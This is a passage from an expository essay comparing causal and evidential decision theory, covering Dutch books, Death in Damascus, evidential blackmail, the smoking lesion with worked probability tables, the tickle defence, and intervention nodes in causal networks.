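If she makes a mistake, she makes it on Tuesday. Anyone who expected to buy a box then should pay on Monday, including someone who followed EDT on Monday and CDT on Tuesday. The loss also doesn't depend on the seller knowing more than the buyer. If it did, it wouldn't count as a Dutch book in the usual sense. A third party could make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to the seller closed.

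Causal theorists can justify some changes of mind. In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice changes once the predictor has examined the agent, because she can then no longer influence what is in the opaque box. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made his prediction on Sunday. The only change is that the purchase becomes the buyer's present choice, so under CDT she can no longer treat it as evidence.

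*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, states the principle behind two-boxing, which is that one should not choose an act if one knows that some identifiable alternative would have left one better off. It reports Ahmed's argument that whatever supports this principle also supports a version for sequences of choices. Paying on Monday violates the sequential version, because the buyer knows that declining twice would have saved her $0.20. A causal theorist can reply that "decline twice" is not an option on Monday for someone who knows that she will buy on Tuesday. This reply defends only the Monday payment, not the Tuesday purchase.

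### Choices that undermine themselves

Whatever the buyer intends to do, her intention gives her evidence that another choice is better. If she intends to buy box 1, she becomes 75% confident that the seller predicted this. Box 2 is then at least 75% likely to be full, so its expected value is at least $1.25 more than its price, and she should switch. If she then intends to buy box 2, the same reasoning favours box 1. If she intends to buy neither, both boxes look like bargains.

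Gibbard and Harper introduced the best-known problem of this kind, Death in Damascus. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. Death has already predicted whether the man will be in Damascus or Aleppo, is waiting in the predicted city, and is hardly ever wrong. If the man's probability that Death is in Aleppo is q, then according to CDT his chance of surviving is q if he stays and 1 − q if he goes to Aleppo. As he comes to think that he will leave, q rises above one half and staying looks better, but as he then comes to think that he will stay, q falls below one half and leaving looks better.

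In 2007 Andy Egan argued that such shifts can make CDT recommend something plainly wrong. In one of his cases, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he much prefers living among psychopaths to dying. For illustration, suppose pressing is worth 1 if Paul is not a psychopath and −10 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. If he initially thinks he has a 5% chance of being a psychopath, the causal value of pressing is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, so CDT tells him to press. If pressing would make him 90% sure that he is one, its value given that he presses is 0.1 − 9 = −8.9. Many philosophers who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem still think Paul should not press the button.

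An agent whose valuation shifts in this way can also lose money on side bets. Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* applies this to Death in Damascus. While the traveller is evenly split between the cities, CDT gives him a 50% chance of survival wherever he goes. As he chooses a city, a bookmaker offers him a bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if he survives. He values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he takes it. Once he has acted, he is sure that Death has foreseen his choice and that he will never collect. The bookmaker now offers him 0.5 for a promise to pay 3 if he survives, and he accepts because he expects never to have to pay. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so he has spent 1 to get back 0.5. Foreseeing the second offer doesn't help him. He will get it and accept it whether or not he makes the first bet, so he still values the first bet at 0.5.

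The forum user Diffractor objected that the method might work for Death in Damascus but not in every case where CDT and EDT disagree, because adding a bet can change which act is best. Demski answered by making the bets very small and reversing their order. The bookmaker sells the agent a bet before she decides, when she relies on ordinary conditional probabilities, and buys it back for less while she is deciding, when she relies on causal ones. This works only if she gives the act in question a probability above zero, and her loss shrinks with that probability, so an agent who is certain what she will do is safe. Demski concluded that an act's causal expectation should equal its conditional expectation, which would mean counting logical connections between choices as causal. He was less sure how much weight to give a Dutch book.

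### Which repairs stop the loss?

One response to unstable choices is to keep deliberating until the valuations settle. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce have both developed versions of this idea, which goes back to Skyrms. An example in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows how it works. An agent may take a red, a green or a transparent box. The transparent one always holds £100, and the other two depend on a prediction:

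| | Predictor expected red | Predictor expected green | Predictor expected transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red box | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Green box | £130 | £70 | £100 |

If the agent thinks all three predictions equally likely, red is worth about £103 and green £100. Leaning towards either option makes the other look better by comparison. Her deliberation settles when she gives herself a two-thirds chance of taking red and a one-third chance of taking green. Both are then worth £110, so she has no reason to lean further towards either.

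In the two-box offer there is only one such resting point, an even split between the two boxes. Declining can't be part of it, because at least one box always looks worth buying. At the even split she is indifferent and has to break the tie. She still loses $0.25 on average if the seller can predict how she breaks it three times out of four, so reaching the resting point does not by itself prevent the loss.

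It does better against another of Ahmed's sure-loss cases, which Schwarz analyses in *A dutch book against CDT?*. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a predictor expected her to press it and pays her $1 if he expected her not to. Not pressing costs nothing. Afterwards she can bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses and then bets, she loses $0.50 whether or not the prediction was right. Ahmed argues that CDT leads her to do this if she starts out more than 50% confident that the predictor expected her to press.

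Schwarz replies that she should not keep her starting confidence after deliberating. The problem seems to have three stable states: deciding to press, worth −$0.50; deciding not to press, worth $0.50; and staying evenly undecided, worth $0. He favours a version of CDT that requires the best of these, so she does not press the button, takes the bet and expects to gain. A version that accepts any stable state might still let her lose, though Schwarz doubts that pressing is stable. His solution does not work for the two-box offer, which has no better stable state for her to choose.

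Randomising protects a buyer only if the seller cannot foresee the result and can neither detect the randomising nor adjust to it. Against such a seller, a buyer who tosses a fair coin to choose a box finds $3 at least half the time and gains at least $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers the coin to the better box, so an agent can follow CDT perfectly and never toss it, breaking ties by a fixed habit such as alphabetical order. If the seller can see her toss a coin and empties both boxes when she does, tossing it causes a loss, and CDT recommends picking a box directly. If he instead leaves both boxes empty whenever he predicts a toss, a buyer who expects this may decline and keep her money. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe further variants that restore the seller's profit by raising the prizes.

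The causal agent would still lose money if she had no probabilities for her own acts, which is how some philosophers think a deliberating agent should be. The argument for buying used only her probabilities for yesterday's prediction, and as long as p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, one of the boxes will look worth more than its price. A related proposal, that a deliberating agent should treat her act as independent of everything in the past, would make matters worse, because an evidential agent would then value the boxes just as a causal agent does and would buy one too. Schwarz, who is not an evidentialist, rejects this proposal as unmotivated. An agent who is unsure what she will do can recognise that a reliable prediction of an act makes that act more likely, without taking the prediction as a reason to perform it.

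A buyer can avoid the loss by using several sets of probabilities for the prediction and judging each option by its expected value under the least favorable set. One set might make box 1 probably empty, and another might do the same for box 2. If the worst case for each box is a 25% chance of $3, each purchase is worth −$0.25 and she declines. On Monday she foresees this and keeps her $0.20. She can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is worth $1,000 more under every set. Of the repairs that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss, only this one stops both losses and keeps two-boxing. However, she must give up the single probability assignment on which ordinary expected utility depends, and she buys neither box even though she knows that one of them holds $3 and she could have either for $1.

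They also consider letting the agent follow whatever plan she would have committed to at the outset. Such an agent turns down Monday's offer, since the plan of buying nothing beats the plan of paying $0.20. She still loses in the original two-box offer, because she has no earlier decision from which to plan. The proposal is also sensitive to irrelevant details. If she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday, she has to take one box, because she would have committed to that on Thursday. If she had no decision to make on Thursday, she would take both boxes.

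In 2011, Dorothy Edgington responded to Egan by proposing a deeper change, conditional causal decision theory, which weights each outcome C of an act A by the probability, given that the agent does A, that A will bring C about. This gives the right answer for the two-box offer. Given that the agent buys box 1, there is a 25% chance that buying it will bring her $3, so the purchase is worth −$0.25 and she declines.

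Mohajeri (2024), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, argues that the theory gets this result by turning into EDT. If A brings C about and the agent does A, then C happens, so the weight on C can never exceed P(C | A). It could be lower only if C might happen without A contributing to it. But a full description of an outcome normally includes something that the act causes. In the smoking lesion problem, one possible outcome of smoking is a short life with the pleasure of smoking. Smoking causes the pleasure, so by Mohajeri's reasoning it contributes to the outcome as a whole, even though it doesn't shorten the agent's life. The weights then equal the conditional probabilities. With a 60% chance of cancer for smokers and 20% for others, smoking is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 and quitting is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the theory tells the agent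 to quit, as EDT does.

Edgington had calculated that her theory recommends smoking, by asking only whether smoking causes the short life. Mohajeri's first argument assumes that an act which causes part of an outcome causes the whole. One could deny this, but his second argument does not need the assumption. If any weight is smaller than the corresponding conditional probability, the weights add up to less than 1, so the result is not an average of the outcomes' values. According to Mohajeri, Edgington accepted in correspondence that her calculation was not a proper way of averaging, and hoped that a proper one could be found. Unless someone finds one, conditional CDT stops the loss but recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, which most causal theorists set out to avoid.

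### Evidential blackmail

An evidential agent declines the two-box offer, but it can lose money to other schemes. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that plays the stock market and has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. The agent assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal and whether the agent would pay him $100 million on receiving a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. The message explains all this without revealing which case holds, and asks for the money.

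EDT recommends paying because, given the message, paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal, so the agent loses only the $100 million payment. Refusing is conclusive evidence of a scandal, which costs $150 million. CDT recommends refusing because paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. If the agent's probability of a scandal after reading the message is s, refusing costs $150s million on average and paying costs $(150s + 100) million, so refusing saves $100 million whatever the value of s.

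The agent's policy determines when the researcher writes to it:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Message arrives; loses $100 million | No message; loses $150 million |
| Agent that would refuse | No message; loses nothing | Message arrives; loses $150 million |

Agents that would pay and agents that would refuse face a scandal equally often, but those that would pay lose $100.2 million on average, while those that would refuse lose $0.6 million. The charge against CDT in the two-box offer applies to EDT here, because the agent pays voluntarily, on the basis of its own calculation, and the researcher has an obvious incentive to set up the scheme.

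An evidentialist can defend paying by comparing only agents who have received the message. Among them, those who pay always lose $100 million and those who refuse always lose $150 million. The agent is unlucky to be the kind that receives such messages, and it can't change that once the message has arrived. The position is consistent, but it closely resembles the causal theorist's defence of two-boxing. Anyone who adopts it can hardly argue that two-boxers must be irrational because they end up poorer.

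The evidentialist can also say that EDT gives good advice before the letter arrives. An EDT agent that could commit itself in advance would choose to refuse, since at that stage its policy is no evidence about the scandal. The letter ties the policy to the scandal, which changes the advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer say the same about the change in EDT's advice when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. On this account, an event explains why EDT's advice changes, whereas no such event explains the change in CDT's advice between Monday and Tuesday. Even so, the explanation does not recover the $100 million, and an EDT agent that cannot commit itself in advance will still pay.

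Evidential agents will also pay to avoid information, as Skyrms noted in 1982. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent hands over £100,000. If she refuses, she will see the contents and, following EDT, take both boxes whatever they hold. With a predictor who is right 95% of the time, refusing therefore has an expected payoff of £51,000. If she pays and takes one box without looking, she expects £950,000 − £100,000 = £850,000, so she pays. A causal agent has no reason to pay, since she would take both boxes either way. This is a weaker case of exploitation than the blackmail, because the agents who pay end up richer on average than those who don't.

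The blackmail is harder for an evidentialist to dismiss. Soares and Fallenstein designed it with Ellery Eells's defence in mind. Eells had argued that an agent who knows enough about its own reasons would usually learn nothing further from its act about matters the act can't affect. Soares and Fallenstein claim that this defence fails when the researcher's prediction is based on the choice the agent is about to make.

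## When do correlations mislead evidential decision theory, and does self-knowledge prevent it?

Eells's defence of EDT is easiest to follow in cases without a predictor, where a hidden condition makes people more likely to choose an act that is itself harmless and also harms them later. In an example from Nozick's 1969 paper, a gene causes both a dreadful disease in middle age and a preference for an academic career. For someone who may have the gene, going to graduate school would be evidence that she has it. The best-known case of this kind is the smoking lesion.

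### The smoking lesion

Suppose half of a population has a lesion that causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke. In the usual version, smoking has no effect on cancer, and people smoke because they enjoy it. In the version below, smoking slightly protects against cancer, so the agent can choose based on health alone. The numbers are invented and describe 1,000 people.

| | Smokers | Smokers who get cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers who get cancer |
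|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Without the lesion | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 245 (49%) | 500 | 110 (22%) |

Smokers do better than non-smokers in each of the first two rows but much worse in the last. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because 80% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 20% of non-smokers. An agent who conditions on her act therefore calculates

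P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49

P(cancer | don't smoke) = 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.22.

If she follows EDT and only wants to avoid cancer, she does not smoke. An agent who calculates the effect of intervening keeps the lesion's probability at 0.5 whatever she does:

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325

P(cancer | do(don't smoke)) = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40.

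If she follows CDT, she smokes. This is the right choice in this population, because 325 of the 1,000 people would get cancer if everyone smoked, compared with 400 if no one did.

People disagree about Newcomb's problem, but hardly anyone thinks the agent should give up smoking because of the lesion. Ahmed, who defends EDT, thinks she should clearly smoke in the usual version, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, knows of nobody who disagrees. The case therefore looks like a straightforward counterexample to EDT.

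The smoking lesion case is also awkward for the argument that two-boxers must be irrational because they end up poorer. Neal imagines a non-smoker asking a smoker with cancer why she is dying if she is so clever. The smoker can reply that she has the lesion through no fault of her own. Anyone who accepts this reply needs a reason to reject the two-boxer's similar excuse that her box was already empty.

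### The tickle defence

Evidentialists usually respond by asking how the lesion causes people to smoke. According to Schwarz in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, it most plausibly gives them a strong urge to smoke, and people can usually tell whether they have such an urge.

Some further numbers, chosen to fit the table, show why this matters. Suppose that 87.5% of people with the lesion have a craving for cigarettes, compared with 12.5% of people without it. Of those with the craving, 90% smoke, and of those without it, 10% do. These last two rates are the same for people with and without the lesion. An agent who has checked whether she has the craving then faces these probabilities:

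| | Lesion | Cancer if she smokes | Cancer if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has the craving | 0.875 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| She has no craving | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The craving is bad news because it raises the probability of the lesion from 0.5 to 0.875. But once she knows about the craving, smoking does not raise that probability any further. Only smoking's protective effect then matters to the choice, so EDT recommends smoking in both rows. A causal agent who knew about the craving would calculate the same figures.

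The name "tickle defence" comes from a thought experiment that Huttegger (2023) recounts in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. If an agent felt a tickle in her little finger whenever the predictor had put the million in the opaque box, she would learn nothing more about the box from her choice. Real agents seldom get such a signal, but Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. On his view, a rational person acts on her beliefs and desires, so a common cause can influence her act only through them.

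Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument formally. Let A be the act, C the common cause and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells's claim is that

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).

An agent who knows T gives it a probability of 1. Since T screens off her act from the common cause, P(A | C) = P(A | not C) for her. Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A) as well. Her act is then evidence only for what it causes.

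Jeffrey reached a similar result without assuming a common cause. He proposed that an agent should choose the act that will look best to her once she has decided on it. An act is ratifiable if, supposing she has finally decided on it, performing it has at least as high an expected utility as performing any alternative. To apply this test, she has to distinguish deciding on an act from performing it, because she must consider deciding on one act and then doing another, perhaps through a slip.

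In the example, suppose that the agent's decision provides all the evidence about the lesion, and that a slip in carrying it out provides none. If she has decided not to smoke, the lesion has a probability of 0.2. Her risk of cancer is 0.22 if she abstains, but would be 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16 if she smoked after all, so abstaining is not ratifiable. If she has decided to smoke, her risk is 0.49 if she does so and 0.58 if she doesn't, so smoking is ratifiable. The test does not always yield an answer, since neither choice is ratifiable in Death in Damascus.

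Neal suspects that people approve of smoking in this case because they can see that it doesn't cause the cancer, and that evidentialists came up with the tickle defence afterwards to reach the same verdict without mentioning causes. Even if he is right about its origin, the defence would still work if agents have the self-knowledge it requires.

### Whose statistics apply to the agent?

Another reply to the counterexample is that nobody has described the case fully. Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* calls the original problem ill-posed, and a comment on the forum post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* says that people discussing the scenario don't agree on what it is.

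If everyone in a population follows EDT with the same beliefs and preferences, and EDT favours one act, they all perform it. Either everyone smokes or nobody does, so the lesion can't be more common among smokers than among non-smokers. If some of them smoke against EDT's recommendation because the lesion overrides their reasoning, they are not really choosing whether to smoke. The statistics must therefore come from people who decide in other ways, and it is unclear what an evidential agent can infer about herself from them.

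This is an instance of the reference-class problem, which is how to decide which group's frequencies to use as one's own probabilities. Suppose 1,000 agents with the same beliefs and preferences all follow EDT, and half of them have the lesion. If they take the figure of 0.22 from the table and abstain, they will expect 220 cases of cancer among them, but there will be 400. If they all smoke, there will be 325. The accurate probabilities for this group are therefore 0.40 if they abstain and 0.325 if they smoke, which are the figures a causal agent would use.

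On this view, an agent who abstains has used the wrong probabilities in EDT. A critic can answer that she had few alternatives. She may have no data on people who reason exactly as she does, and if she uses the whole population's statistics unchanged, she abstains. She could discard the correlation between smoking and the lesion from those statistics and keep the correlation between smoking and lower risk among people with the same lesion status. That gives the right answer, but EDT has no rule for which correlations to discard. In this example, the correlation she should discard corresponds to the causal model's arrow from the lesion to smoking, which an intervention on smoking cuts.

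Evidentialists reply that EDT was never meant to supply an agent's probabilities. Any agent needs a model that connects data about others to her own situation, including a causal theorist, who has to decide which causal graph to draw. This is fair, but it means that EDT gives good advice in the lesion case only if the agent has already worked out, by some other means, that her choice differs from the choices in the data.

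Neal thinks a different version of the story blocks both replies. In it, everyone wants to smoke and knows that the correlation with cancer is not causal. Interviews reveal no difference between smokers' and non-smokers' beliefs and desires. The remaining explanation is that the lesion affects which decision rule people use. People with the lesion tend to find CDT convincing and smoke, while people without it tend to find EDT convincing and abstain. The agent has no distinctive craving to notice beforehand, and she learns which group she probably belongs to only by working out what to do.

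Eells and Ahmed both considered and rejected this possibility. Eells held that a rational agent uses the correct decision rule whether or not she has the lesion. Neal answers that this requires everyone in the population to be perfectly rational, but the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people can be wrong about decision theory for decades. Ahmed pointed out that a realistic lesion would also increase smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation. CDT and EDT agree about what those people should do, so the lesion must work through something other than a preference for one of the theories. Neal accepts this conclusion for Ahmed's version of the case but not for his own, in which everyone has heard of the correlation.

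In Neal's version, EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal would still smoke. He compares the case to one where someone notices that people who make what she considers good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones. She would hardly try to avoid cancer by making decisions she considered bad. Some evidentialists accept that one should abstain when the lesion works through the decision rule, because the case then has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. They can't also claim that EDT always agrees with the common verdict that one should smoke.

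### Conditioning on everything that goes into the choice

The computer scientist Paul Christiano argues more generally that EDT and CDT agree. The tickle defence concerns the agent's beliefs and desires, whereas his argument covers every input to her decision, including her observations and the procedure by which she decides. He asks the evidential agent to condition on "I do x after receiving inputs z" rather than just "I do x".

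Suppose that a causal model describes the agent's situation, that it includes the agent herself, and that her beliefs have all the independences the graph implies. Let X be her act, let Z be all the parents of X, and let V be all the remaining variables. One factor of the joint probability P(v, x, z) is then P(x | z). To condition on x and z, she divides the joint probability by

P(x, z) = P(x | z) × P(z).

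The factor P(x | z) appears in both, so it cancels. Intervening on X deletes the same factor and does not change P(z), since the inputs come before the act. For any outcome y, therefore,

P(y | x, z) = P(y | do(x), z).

The step requires P(x | z) to be positive, so it does not cover acts that the agent is certain not to perform. The argument also uses the network without an intervention node, a variable that records whether someone has set the act from outside.

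Christiano also concludes from this result that once the agent knows the inputs to her choice, she can ignore everything upstream of them, including the complicated history that made her who she is. He argues that for an evidentialist, a causal diagram is a convenient record of which things are independent of which others, and she need not say what causation is beyond that. He allows one important exception. When an agent has an exact copy, or when someone reasons accurately about what she will do, an evidentialist may treat the output of her reasoning as something that influences distant events. She then disagrees with an ordinary causal theorist, who considers only physical causes.

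Critics reply that the agent has to know which variables directly cause her act, and a joint distribution does not identify them. The evidentialist can answer that any decision procedure must have access to its own inputs, so knowing them does not require a causal model of the whole world. This answer works for observations and for reasons the agent has consciously considered, but not for a lesion that affects her without her noticing, because the lesion is a direct cause of her act that she cannot inspect.

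### Demski's theorem

Demski has proved a related result that does not require the agent to observe every cause of her decision. The theorem assumes that causal and evidential agents use the same Bayesian network, though only the causal agent reads its arrows as causes. If they can observe all the parents of the act, they must agree, for the reason just given, so any disagreement depends on a parent that they can't observe.

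The theorem lets agents choose mixed strategies. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each act, and the agent then acts at random according to those probabilities. Let D be the mixed strategy and A the act that results. Demski makes four assumptions:

- Every act has at least some small probability ε, so that all the conditional probabilities exist.
- Apart from this minimum, the agent gives probability only to acts with the highest expected utility, calculated by her own theory.
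- She knows D when she evaluates her acts, so her choice has to remain best once she knows that she has made it. This is a form of ratifiability.
- D is the only parent of A.

Under these assumptions, the evidential and causal agents have the same stable mixed strategies. Since D is the only parent of A, it screens off A from everything that A does not influence. The agent knows D, so conditioning on A gives her no further information about earlier causes, and P(o | a) equals P(o | do(a)) for every act and outcome. The two theories therefore assign the same expected utilities to the acts, and the other assumptions apply equally to both agents. If more than one strategy is stable, the theorem does not determine which one an agent will choose.

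In the lesion case, let r be the probability that she has the lesion, given the strategy she knows she has chosen. Her risk of cancer is 0.70r + 0.10(1 − r) if she doesn't smoke and 0.60r + 0.05(1 − r) if she does, which is lower for every r. Her only stable strategy is to smoke with the highest probability that the first assumption allows, even if all she knows about her desires is which strategy they led her to choose.

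Demski also relaxes the assumption that the agent knows her strategy exactly. If she knows it approximately and her choices change smoothly with her beliefs, her act can be only weak evidence about earlier causes. The two theories' valuations then converge as her self-knowledge improves. In another version, D is her own estimate of how likely she is to perform each act, so she does not need to randomise.

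The fourth assumption is harder to defend, and Demski's *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018) calls it the hardest to swallow. It fails if something other than the agent's strategy influences what she does. Bas van Fraassen suggested such a case, in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Schwarz reports and accepts Ahmed's reply that the agent's real options are then to refrain or to try to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. This reply also suits Demski's theorem, because it redefines the act so that the agent's strategy is its only parent. Demski argues that an agent whose random choices had hidden causes couldn't run reliable experiments and would learn the wrong causal model, but he admits this argument is weak.

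### The price in Newcomb's problem

If self-knowledge removes the misleading correlation in the smoking lesion, it should also do so in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) show in *Functional Decision Theory* that renaming the variables in a causal agent's model of Newcomb's problem gives her model of the smoking lesion. The lesion replaces the agent's predisposition, and cancer replaces the empty box. Khan concludes the same about Eells's version of EDT, which takes both boxes.

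Demski's theorem leads to the same conclusion if the predictor can judge the agent's strategy but cannot foresee which option she will randomly choose. Suppose she must give each option a probability of at least 1%, and the predictor has a 95% chance of correctly identifying the option she favours.

| Strategy she knows she has | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box with probability 99% | $950,000 | $951,000 |
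| Both boxes with probability 99% | $50,000 | $51,000 |

Whichever strategy she has chosen, the chance that the opaque box is full is fixed for her, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. Favouring one box is therefore unstable, so she ends up favouring both boxes and gets about $51,000 on average. By the same reasoning, she defects in a prisoner's dilemma against someone who merely resembles her. If the predictor could also foresee the random choice, the prediction would be correlated with her act in a way that her strategy doesn't explain, and the theorem would not apply.

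This is hard for many evidentialists to accept, because one-boxing is a large part of EDT's appeal. Huttegger says they must choose between defending one-boxing and bringing causal considerations into EDT. Demski accepts the second result and concludes that agents who want to do well in such problems should rely on a method such as bargaining or following a policy chosen in advance, instead of evaluating single acts.

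An evidentialist who wants to smoke and take one box needs a relevant difference between the two cases. She might say that the lesion works through a craving, which she can notice before she decides, whereas the predictor has judged how she will reason, which she finds out only by reasoning. This difference exists in the usual stories but disappears in Neal's version, where the lesion also affects how people reason, so there she would have to abstain from smoking.

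### How well do agents know themselves?

The agreement between the theories depends on self-knowledge that many agents may lack. Schwarz sees no reason why a rational agent must know her own desires. Decision theory requires her to choose what is best given her beliefs and desires, and she could do so reliably without being able to report them. According to many psychological theories, people are also influenced by desires they don't know they have.

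Schwarz offers a version of the smoking lesion in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that people with the gene would accept cancer for the sake of smoking. The agent doesn't have the gene, but she doesn't know this. She slightly prefers to smoke, but cares far more about avoiding cancer. Her ignorance matters because everyone with the gene smokes, so not smoking would be excellent evidence that she is healthy. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, while CDT recommends smoking. Schwarz is not completely sure that the story is coherent, but he thinks that any coherent case in which EDT gives clearly bad advice counts against it, however unrealistic the case is.

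Ahmed suggests that such an agent would discover her desire as she deliberates. Schwarz replies that this information comes too late. While she is undecided, smoking remains bad news. Once she is certain she will smoke, it is no longer news, but she has already made her decision and the expected utility of not smoking is undefined.

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes an agent whose beliefs include no information about its own utility function. A separate part of the agent combines the beliefs with the utility function to choose an act. But this kind of ignorance can mislead a causal agent too. Suppose smoking is worth 10 to people with a certain gene and −90 to everyone else, only people with the gene ever choose to smoke, and half the population has it. An agent who has the gene but doesn't know it would gain 10 by smoking. EDT recommends smoking, because choosing to smoke would show that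 she has the gene. Under CDT, the expected value of smoking is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so she abstains. Agents who don't know their own desires are therefore a poor test of which theory is better.

Even agents who can examine themselves may stop deliberating too soon. In a model by Skyrms, which Huttegger describes, an agent facing Newcomb's problem keeps raising the probability of whichever option currently looks better. Her choice is strong evidence about whether the box contains the million while she is undecided, but becomes weaker evidence as she grows more certain of what she will do. If she starts out undecided, she moves towards taking one box until the million is only 0.001 more probable given that she takes one box than given that she takes both. The options are then equally good, so she stops, almost certain to take one box. An agent who starts out nearly certain to take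 both boxes ends up taking both.

Huttegger answers that a rational agent has no reason to stop thinking just because two options are tied, since further reflection could still weaken the correlation. In his model, the two conditional probabilities converge, and the agent ends up certain to take both boxes. But Huttegger assumes rather than shows that reflection will eventually remove the correlation, and his result is limited to certain problems. Khan applies the same approach to a version of Death in Damascus in which fleeing carries a small penalty, and finds that the outcome can depend on how self-knowledge develops during deliberation.

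In some cases, introspection would not be enough to remove the correlation. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor guesses people's choices with 80% accuracy, perhaps using church membership, library records or bowling scores. A participant can know her beliefs and desires perfectly without knowing which facts about her background influenced her reasoning or which ones the predictor used. She can't condition on inputs she doesn't know, so her choice remains evidence about what the box contains, and EDT recommends taking one box.

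The amount of self-knowledge the defence requires depends on the stakes. In the lesion example, suppose that after introspection an agent's probability of having the lesion is 0.5 if she abstains. EDT then recommends smoking as long as her probability of having it if she smokes is below about 0.64, so even fairly crude introspection may be enough. In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking both boxes only if the two conditional probabilities of the million differ by less than 0.001. An evidential agent with ordinary, incomplete self-knowledge could therefore smoke and still take one box, as many evidentialists would like. But if the transparent box held $200,000, she would take both boxes if the probabilities differed by less than 0.2.

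## Can a network be built in which conditioning gives the same answer as intervening?

An agent who relies on self-knowledge to remove a misleading correlation has to find out what influences her choice. Some defenders of causal models concede that she could instead add variables to her network until conditioning on one of them gives the same probabilities as intervening. She could then follow EDT to the conclusions CDT would reach. They think emulating CDT this way takes so much work that anyone who wants its conclusions would do better to use a causal model from the start.

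### Adding an intervention node

We start with a causal model that contains an act A with two possible values, 0 and 1. Z stands for the parents of A, and P is the joint distribution when nobody intervenes. We then add an intervention node F with three values: "leave alone", "set to 0" and "set to 1". F has no parents, and its only arrow goes to A.

Every variable except A keeps its old table. A has gained a parent, so it needs a new one. Writing P* for probabilities in the enlarged network, the new table is:

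P*(A = a | Z = z, F = leave alone) = P(A = a | Z = z)

P*(A = a | Z = z, F = set to a) = 1

P*(A = a | Z = z, F = set to the other value) = 0.

If F is "leave alone", A responds to its usual causes. Otherwise A takes the value that F gives it, whatever Z may be.

To see that this works, let x be any combination of values for the original variables. The probability of x together with a value f of the new node is the product

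P*(f, x) = P*(f) × P*(value of A | z, f) × (one factor P(v | parents of V) for each other variable V).

To condition on F = set to a, divide by P*(F = set to a). This cancels the first factor. The second factor is 1 if A has the value a in x, and 0 if it does not. So P*(x | F = set to a) is zero for every combination in which A differs from a, and for the rest it is the original product without A's factor. Deleting A's factor and holding A at a is exactly what an intervention does. Adding up the combinations in which an outcome variable Y has the value y gives

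P*(y | F = set to a) = P(y | do(A = a)).

Conditioning on F = leave alone returns the original distribution P.

The probabilities of F's values cancel, so the agent can use any positive probabilities for them. She also does not need to know Z, whereas Christiano's argument in the previous section required her to observe all the inputs to her choice. His argument did not cover acts that those inputs rule out. Here she can consider setting A to a value it would never take by itself, provided the other tables have entries for that case.

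### The smoking lesion with an extra node

In the smoking lesion example, half the population has the lesion, and smoking is slightly protective. Suppose there are 3,000 people. A third decide for themselves whether to smoke, an experimenter makes another third smoke, and she prevents the rest from smoking.

| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Cases of cancer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
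| Left alone, smoke | 400 | 100 | 245 | 0.49 |
| Left alone, don't smoke | 100 | 400 | 110 | 0.22 |
| Set to smoke | 500 | 500 | 325 | 0.325 |
| Set not to smoke | 500 | 500 | 400 | 0.40 |

The first two rows reproduce the figures that lead a simple evidential agent to give up smoking. The last two give the causal agent's figures, calculated by ordinary conditioning. An agent who follows EDT and regards her options as "set to smoke" and "set not to smoke" therefore smokes. She does not have to look for a craving or ask how the lesion affects her reasoning, because the probability that she has the lesion is 0.5 on either option.

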